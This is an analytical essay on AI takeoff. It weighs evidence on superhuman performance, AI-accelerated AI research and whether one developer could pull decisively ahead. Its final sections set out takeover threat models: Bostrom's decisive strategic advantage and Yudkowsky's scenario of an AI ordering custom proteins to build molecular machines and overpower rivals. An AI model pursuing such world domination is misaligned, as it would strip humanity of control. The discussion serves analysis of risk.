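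That answer does not rule out a slow singularity. If machines more capable than people took over the direction of research over thirty years, institutions would have time to adapt, but the old assumption that human minds drive technological change would still fail. Narayanan and Kapoor need their claim that people will stay in control to rule this out, and evidence of slow adoption cannot establish that claim.

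## How far above human ability can machines go?

How long people could stay in control of machines more capable than themselves depends partly on how much more capable the machines are. "Superhuman" can mean three things, and claims about each need their own evidence.

1. Machines are better than the average person. To show this, researchers have to give an ordinary sample of people the same task, with the same time and tools.
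2. Machines are better than the best experts. The comparison then has to use leading experts who are trying hard, or problems that such experts have attempted without success.
3. Machines stand to us as we stand to animals. Winning is not enough here, because a chess champion also beats everyone else without having a different kind of mind. People would have to be unable to follow what the machine does, however long they studied it and however many of them worked together.

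Vinge's strong superhumanity is a claim of the last kind, as is Chalmers's AI++.

### Results by field

| Field and date | Human comparison | Machine result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Garry Kasparov, the world champion | Deep Blue won 3.5 to 2.5 |
| Go, 2016 | Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals | AlphaGo won 4 to 1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | Mathematicians wrote the problems and know the answers | 97.6%, against about 5% in July 2025 |
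| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | People can solve every environment | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| Persuasion, June 2026 | Champion debaters and professional canvassers | More persuasive than the debaters, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations |
| Open-ended AI research, July 2026 | The authors of two papers | The authors rejected both results |

Machines have moved further ahead in chess and Go since those matches. The best chess programs have ratings of around 3,600 on computer lists, while Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. The two scales match only roughly, but if they matched exactly, Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against such a program. In Go, a handicap measures the gap more directly. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, two extra stones at the start and still won. But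 professionals have guessed that they would need only three or four stones against a perfect player. If they are right, no machine can be further ahead than that, because the game limits how much skill can achieve.

A machine can also be superhuman on average and still have gaps that a person can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another program had found.

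FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. Its publisher, Epoch AI, found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, so the two scores in the table come from different sets. But the corrections alone cannot explain the rise from 5% to 98%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. No individual mathematician is an expert in all the fields the test covers. But people wrote the answers, so even a perfect score cannot show that a machine knows more than mathematicians do collectively.

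ARC-AGI-3 tests something that people find much easier. It puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Both of Astra's scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best model in March had scored about 0.5% at most. Astra's lower score used a standard set-up that treats every company's models alike, which makes it the fairer one for comparing models. It still falls short of people. The higher score used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available during a long session. The difference suggests that much of the shortfall came from the software around the model.

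The persuasion study, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared machines with people who persuade for a living or in championships, so it is better evidence that machines can beat experts. The machines' threefold lead in donations is large, but an excellent canvasser might have a similar lead over a poor one.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

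Unsolved problems can test machines beyond what people already know. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average selected result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family represents one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of them. The figure is rough because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

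About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

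A proof can be correct but unimportant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. He found seven notable and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Solving an old problem can also seem a greater achievement than it is. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, one mathematician told Scientific American that two recent papers showed people had not been stuck on one of the problems.

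OpenAI also chose which problems and results to publish, and Sutherland wants it to release the failures too. A February 2026 challenge called First Proof was better designed because entrants could not pick the questions that suited their models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that mathematicians chose ten research questions unlikely to be in the models' training data and gave entrants a week to solve them. Ten questions are too few to measure ability precisely.

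The most impressive result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so this result meets the standard for beating the best experts. A person and a machine produced the proof together, although Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

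Certifying the statement matters because Lean checks only the code, not whether it matches the paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, does not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code proves the result. In October OpenAI also claimed an existence proof for Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics. Outsiders could not assess it because the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

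### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

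Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else tackles their own question. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the study fits the other evidence that machines do best when they can quickly test their work on a computer or against an opponent. They get much less feedback when deciding which experiment is worth running or whether a result means anything.

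### Why there may be a lot of room above us

Current figures support Good's point that brains are limited in speed and size. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at about 100 metres a second, so they take about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

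Machines can also use far more energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. But on Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, the brain uses about 10^-15 joules per calculation, while Nvidia's H100 processor uses about 700 times as much. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, chips could in theory become more than 200,000 times as efficient before reaching that limit.

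Copying gives machines another advantage. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AIs could each learn from different experiences and then share the resulting changes to their internal settings directly. But they also cite the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who counters that people have to form compact, general ideas about the world because they take in and give out information so slowly. A machine without this bottleneck may not need such ideas and so may never learn to form them.

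There is a mathematical definition of the highest possible intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use to explain what they mean by superintelligence, averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments count for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, although programs can approximate it. The score is a formal reply to Kelly's objection that no single scale ranks minds, but someone still has to choose how to weight the environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so we can't use it to measure how far below the maximum humans are.

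### Limits that more intelligence cannot remove

Kelly argued that slow experiments would hold AI back, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Experiments also produce limited information. If a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 52%, a trial needs about 9,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A superintelligence might design a better treatment or find something more informative to measure, but it could not get the same certainty from the same measurements on 50 patients.

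Some problems also require an enormous amount of computation. The standard example, 3-SAT, asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so as to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. If each extra variable doubled the work, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more variables. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture in computer science, the work does grow exponentially in the worst case, though it doesn't necessarily double with each added variable.

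AI may have overturned that conjecture. On 26 October OpenAI published a method that it says solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean confirmed a slightly weaker version of the result, which would still refute the hypothesis. The two computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis are organising an independent review with a colleague from MIT. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the matter as unsettled on 7 November.

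To see how much such a discovery could matter, suppose the work for n variables grew as 2^√n instead of 2^n (this is not OpenAI's formula). A computer that can perform 2^60 steps could then handle 3,600 variables instead of 60, and one a million times faster could handle 6,400 instead of 80. OpenAI cautions that practical gains will need much more research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. Even where a worst-case limit holds, it may matter little, because programs can often find good approximate answers with much less work.

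Chaotic systems impose a different limit, because small errors in the initial measurements grow until a forecast becomes useless. Suppose the error doubles every period, starting at e, and the forecast remains useful until the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts:

T = log₂(E/e)

If measurements become a million times more precise, the measurement error e is a million times smaller, and the forecast horizon T rises by log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 periods. Another millionfold gain in precision adds only another 20. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements faces the same limit.

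Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold reduction in initial errors would extend useful weather forecasts by up to five days. This implies that errors double about every day and a half, so 20 doublings would take a month. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster. But the sensitivity that limits forecasts can help someone control a system, since small pushes can have large effects. A machine that could continually measure and correct a chaotic system might steer it without being able to predict it far ahead.

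### Are machines to us as we are to animals?

No evidence so far shows machines surpassing people the way people surpass dogs. The best candidate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that its roughly 17 million lines of code are too many for any person to digest. At a minute a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one reader would need about 140 years. But a thousand mathematicians could divide the lines between them and finish in about seven weeks, while a thousand dogs could not read any of them. People also understand what the proof establishes and why they can trust the checker. The proof is therefore evidence, so far, that machines can do far more work than people, which is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong form.

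Chess grandmasters have learned from a program that plays far better than they do. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on positions that required those ideas.

The same method could test the larger claim. A machine would try to teach people the ideas behind its best results in several fields, and researchers would check whether the students could apply them to new problems. The students should include large teams of experts with years to study and ordinary computers to help. If they kept failing, the gap between machine and human ability would look like a difference in kind, not just degree. Researchers would first have to show that the machine can teach ideas people already understand, because otherwise the failure might only reflect poor explanations.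 A badly written proof can confuse an expert even when its ideas are within human understanding, and Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop.

If the students succeeded, this would show only that people can still understand that machine's ideas. A later machine might produce ideas that nobody could learn.

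## Does AI speed up its own improvement?

How soon more capable AI arrives depends partly on how much today's AI helps to build it. AI already writes code and runs experiments for the companies that develop it, so some feedback exists. But runaway improvement requires AI to speed up AI progress enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of each further step.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" hides this difference. The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out in a note for METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without human help. A company can therefore truthfully announce recursive self-improvement when no runaway is under way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Whitfill, Cunningham and seven co-authors,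 asks more precisely whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

### How much software improves when research doubles

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to make AI twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that needs 18, it takes four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings arrive faster still.

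Let λ be the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles, so that progress accelerates if λ is above 1. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, λ converts into the returns parameter of the earlier growth model:

r = 2 − 1/λ

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of λ from several fields, mostly by Epoch AI.

| Field | λ | r |
|---|---|---|
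| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming, a type of planning problem | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 1.3 (range 0.75 to 1.6) |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 1.75 |

Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch compared this growth with the growth in the number of researchers. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divided the typical algorithm's improvement of 28% a year by the growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, which was about 7% a year.

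They then adjusted the figures by judgement. Better ways to use a trained model and new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure could each raise λ by up to a factor of two, so their best guess was 1 to 4. But all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and the extra chips may explain some of it. For a fixed stock of chips, they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2. The later estimate of 1.2 that Davidson and colleagues used is no more decisive, because its range also extends well below and well above 1.

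Progress could be fast even if λ is below 1. Suppose AI takes over all the research when software is doubling every month, and λ is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year. Institutions would have little time to adjust even though progress was slowing.

### What the AI companies report

These estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. The most detailed evidence about the present is an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. It rates tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research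 and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic therefore used its own product to assess itself, and Claude may misjudge how much of the work it is doing.

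Even a perfectly accurate index would measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If a task takes a week whether a person or Claude is in charge, putting Claude in charge changes the index but doesn't speed up research. Other figures come closer to measuring speed, and most of those in the table appear in the review of evidence by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
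|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up that staff reported from using Claude | About fourfold | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
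| Share of research computing power used by AI for coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |

Progress does not necessarily grow in proportion to lines of code, because an AI can write long programs that a person would have kept short or never started. The OpenAI figure measures what the company put in, and is mainly evidence that the company considers the results worth paying for.

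Self-reported speed-ups have been unreliable. In a METR trial with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved greatly since, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check on an Anthropic risk report, notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about speed-ups. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

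Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. This is compatible with the fourfold speed-up its staff reported, because people can finish their own tasks much sooner while something else delays the project as a whole.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but it could not keep a research programme going alone.

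### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a test of whether a runaway is already under way. They multiply three numbers:

strength of the loop = λ × a × b

b is how much AI capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and a is how much research effort rises with each step in capability. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of a and b is above 1.

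They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Multiplying a model's training compute by e (about 2.7) raises its score by about 6.5 points. They assume that better software has the same effect, so b is 6.5. They set λ at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop is then strong enough if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

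They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and a fourfold speed-up by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.6. They think fourfold is probably an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be only about 4% per point.

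The calculation is a sensible first attempt, but its result depends heavily on λ. Published estimates of the annual improvement in software efficiency range from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples each year in every case, the threshold varies widely across these estimates.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | λ | Productivity gain needed per point |
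|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. λ is probably too high in that row, because research effort has also grown faster since companies began using AI heavily for coding. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on which of several uncertain estimates is used.

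The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold speed-up had come with the last nine points, the gain over those nine would have been close to the 15% threshold. The authors think the feedback is strengthening, and they observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Whitfill and Cunningham write in their note for METR that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

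### What the trends from outside the companies show

If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, independent measures of capability should have started to climb faster. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, more than twice as fast as its average rate since 2019. Some of that speed came from a modelling choice, and a correction in March 2026 cut recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

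Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers longer times unreliable, so the horizon shows an acceleration from 2024 but cannot show whether there was another in 2026.

Epoch's index has no such ceiling yet. Epoch found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. The extra point a year is too small to count as a new acceleration.

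Steady growth in chips, spending and software alone explains this pace fairly well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, that should raise the index by about 15 points a year, almost exactly what Epoch observed. AI may still be contributing, since software progress might have slowed without its help as ideas got harder to find.

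Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a sceptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models have become more capable in general without getting much better at the work the feedback loop needs. But flat scores on one company's tasks could also reflect a few obstacles common to many of the tasks, and scores might jump once a model overcame them.

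A paper published the same month suggests the opposite. It has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Any such extrapolation extends far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

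### Computing power and experiments

If AI speeds up only part of research, the rest limits the overall gain. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the first part and 20 for the second, so the overall speed-up is about 3.6. Making the first part a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up to 4.8, and no improvement to that part alone could raise it above 5. Extending the tenfold speed-up to half of the remaining work would raise it to 5.3.

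The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, so human review now slows the work. Better AI could take over the reviewing too, if people trusted it to check its own code.

Experiments are harder to speed up because they need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments, and only 10% for the final training of models it released. A million AI researchers with the same chips would have more ideas to test but could not run many more large tests. Whitfill and his colleague Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

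Eth and Davidson think AI could find ways around the shortage of computing power. Better software lets each experiment use less of it, and AI could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. It could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

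Small experiments are less helpful if the best ideas work only at large scale. One study found that algorithms improved training efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the computing power for training. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise C until A reaches 10 and C reaches 100. After that, even perfect algorithms can't raise C further without more chips. AI can help pay for those chips, because more capable models earn more money, but this route is slower and also depends on local politics. At least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after residents opposed them.

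AI may also improve only the parts of training that are easy to test. For example, if the code that runs on the chips achieves half of their theoretical speed, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then speed up briefly and stop, unless AI also learned to improve the parts that are harder to judge, such as the basic design of the model.

Each generation of AI also takes time to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time per feedback cycle rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. Eth and Davidson expect developers to shorten the cycle. For instance, if training became 30 times more efficient, a company could take a third of the time to train a model that needed ten times as much work. But it would also have to test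 the model before relying on it, and testing could become the slowest step.

### How to tell that a runaway has begun

Fast progress alone would not prove a runaway, because a company can speed up research by hiring people and buying chips. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences shows that a runaway could also start unnoticed. His model uses the ratio of how strongly each gain in AI feeds back into research to how quickly further research gets harder. Just after this ratio passes 1, the extra acceleration is so slight that it looks like ordinary progress. Even when the ratio is well above 1, the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration. At a ratio of 1.5 with three-month cycles, an extra gain in capability can multiply by at most 1.5 per cycle, or about fivefold in a year.

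Looking at one company at a time could also miss a runaway. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two similar laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.6 at that laboratory and 0.5 at its rival, which copies its methods. Neither would have a runaway alone, but together they turn each gain of 1 into further gains of 1.1, so the improvements keep growing.

Outsiders currently have little evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track, among other measures, how their research spending divides between people and capital. Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials of how much each more capable model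 adds to research. A gain that stayed above the threshold for several models in a row would be an early warning.

The clearest evidence would be equal gains arriving at shorter and shorter intervals, after allowing for growth in the industry's supply of researchers and chips. At the present rate, ten points on Epoch's index take about eight months. If the next ten took five months and the ten after that took three, and extra researchers or chips did not explain the change, AI would be speeding up its own improvement.

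## Will one system pull ahead of the rest?

If AI starts to speed up its own improvement, the first developer to benefit could get far enough ahead of the others to impose an AI governor on the world without anyone's agreement. If several developers stay close together, none can do this, and a global brain, a society of AI minds or an ordinary economy of rivals becomes more likely.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

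Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both men expected rapid change, and Hanson had already predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. They disagreed about where the growth would happen.

According to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability". One AI would improve itself over weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson expected many inventors and firms to make the improvements, which would then spread by trade and copying. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, when gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. A project that tried to make every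 advance alone would compete with everyone else's combined work.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discusses a puzzle that favours Hanson. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should keep pulling further ahead, but this doesn't happen. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Our ancestors did pull ahead of chimpanzees, however, because useful genes could not cross from one species to the other. The dispute is therefore largely about whether improvements in AI spread between projects, as ideas spread between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

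The table sets some of the conditions he listed against the situation in late 2026.

| Condition | One project pulls ahead if | Many stay close if | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the AIs | They are too different to share improvements | They are similar enough to share them | Most leading models use variants of one design, the transformer |
| Secrecy | Leaders keep their methods to themselves | Selling or publishing pays better | Leading American companies publish little, but several Chinese ones release their models |
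| Number of leading projects | Few | Very many | About three, with several more close behind |
| Final steps to superintelligence | They bring a sudden jump | They come gradually, in many places | Unknown |

Yudkowsky thought that fast enough growth would outweigh everything else. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in that time, and the discoverer would gain more by using it than by selling it. He didn't consider five seconds plausible, but the same logic applies less strongly to five days. He leaned towards a single winner, but conceded that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, which moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

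Events since then have partly supported each of them. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results on many tests and published its method, which is the kind of copying Hanson expected. But a single training process now makes a model better at law, programming and chemistry together, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a market in separate skills.

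Yudkowsky has also changed his account of how one system might pull ahead. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce leaps large enough for this to happen before self-improvement begins. Evidence against runaway self-improvement would therefore not rule out a single leader.

### How much a lead is worth

A lead in time becomes more valuable as progress gets faster. If capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is more capable by a factor of:

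advantage = 2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 7-day lead | Advantage from a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 1.04 | 2 |
| Month | 1.17 | 16 |
| Week | 2 | About 170,000 |

The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, so a system four months ahead of another can currently complete tasks about twice as long.

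The returns parameter r from the earlier growth model determines how the advantage from a head start changes over time. When r is 1, a project with a fixed lead in time stays ahead by the same factor. When r is 0.5, a four-month lead puts a project 27% ahead after one year of growth but only 6% ahead after ten. When r is 1.5, a seven-day lead puts a project 4% ahead a year before the equation breaks down, ahead by a factor of 4 a week before, and ahead by a factor of 64 on the last day. This is how Yudkowsky could argue that a project only seven days ahead might end up able to shut down all its competitors.

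These figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If rivals can instead copy every advance within two months, the lead never exceeds two months. With capability doubling monthly, the leader would then be at most 4 times as capable as its rivals, rather than 16 times. But if capability doubled weekly, a two-month lead would make it about 400 times as capable. Copying therefore keeps rivals close only if it speeds up as capability growth does.

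### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project dominate the world completely. He thought one project would probably gain this advantage if the transition to superintelligence took days, and that several projects would probably remain in contention if it took decades. If it took months or years, either could happen.

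A system that gains an advantage may not use it to take control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons to hold back. Bostrom expected an AI to be less restrained, because it might not share human caution and would not depend on subordinates who could refuse an order.

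An AI 16 times as capable as its rivals might still be unable to defeat them. A country that had fallen behind in AI could keep its nuclear weapons, and the leader would have to disarm it before it could retaliate. New weapons also take time to build, though Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not need ordinary factories. In one of his scenarios, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver custom proteins within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machines. A lead of weeks could be decisive if such machines are possible and the AI can design them with few experiments, but if they take years of trial and error, rivals have time to catch up or strike first.

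### The race in late 2026

So far, no developer has come close to such a lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days.

These figures make the race look somewhat closer than it was, because they count models instead of companies. OpenAI's o1 took first place from OpenAI's o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically meaningful.

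The lead also changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 59. Anthropic regained it with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 27 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum setting. At the next setting down, the top models were tied at 62.

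Which system leads can also depend on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics when it came out in September, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it 167 to 164 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

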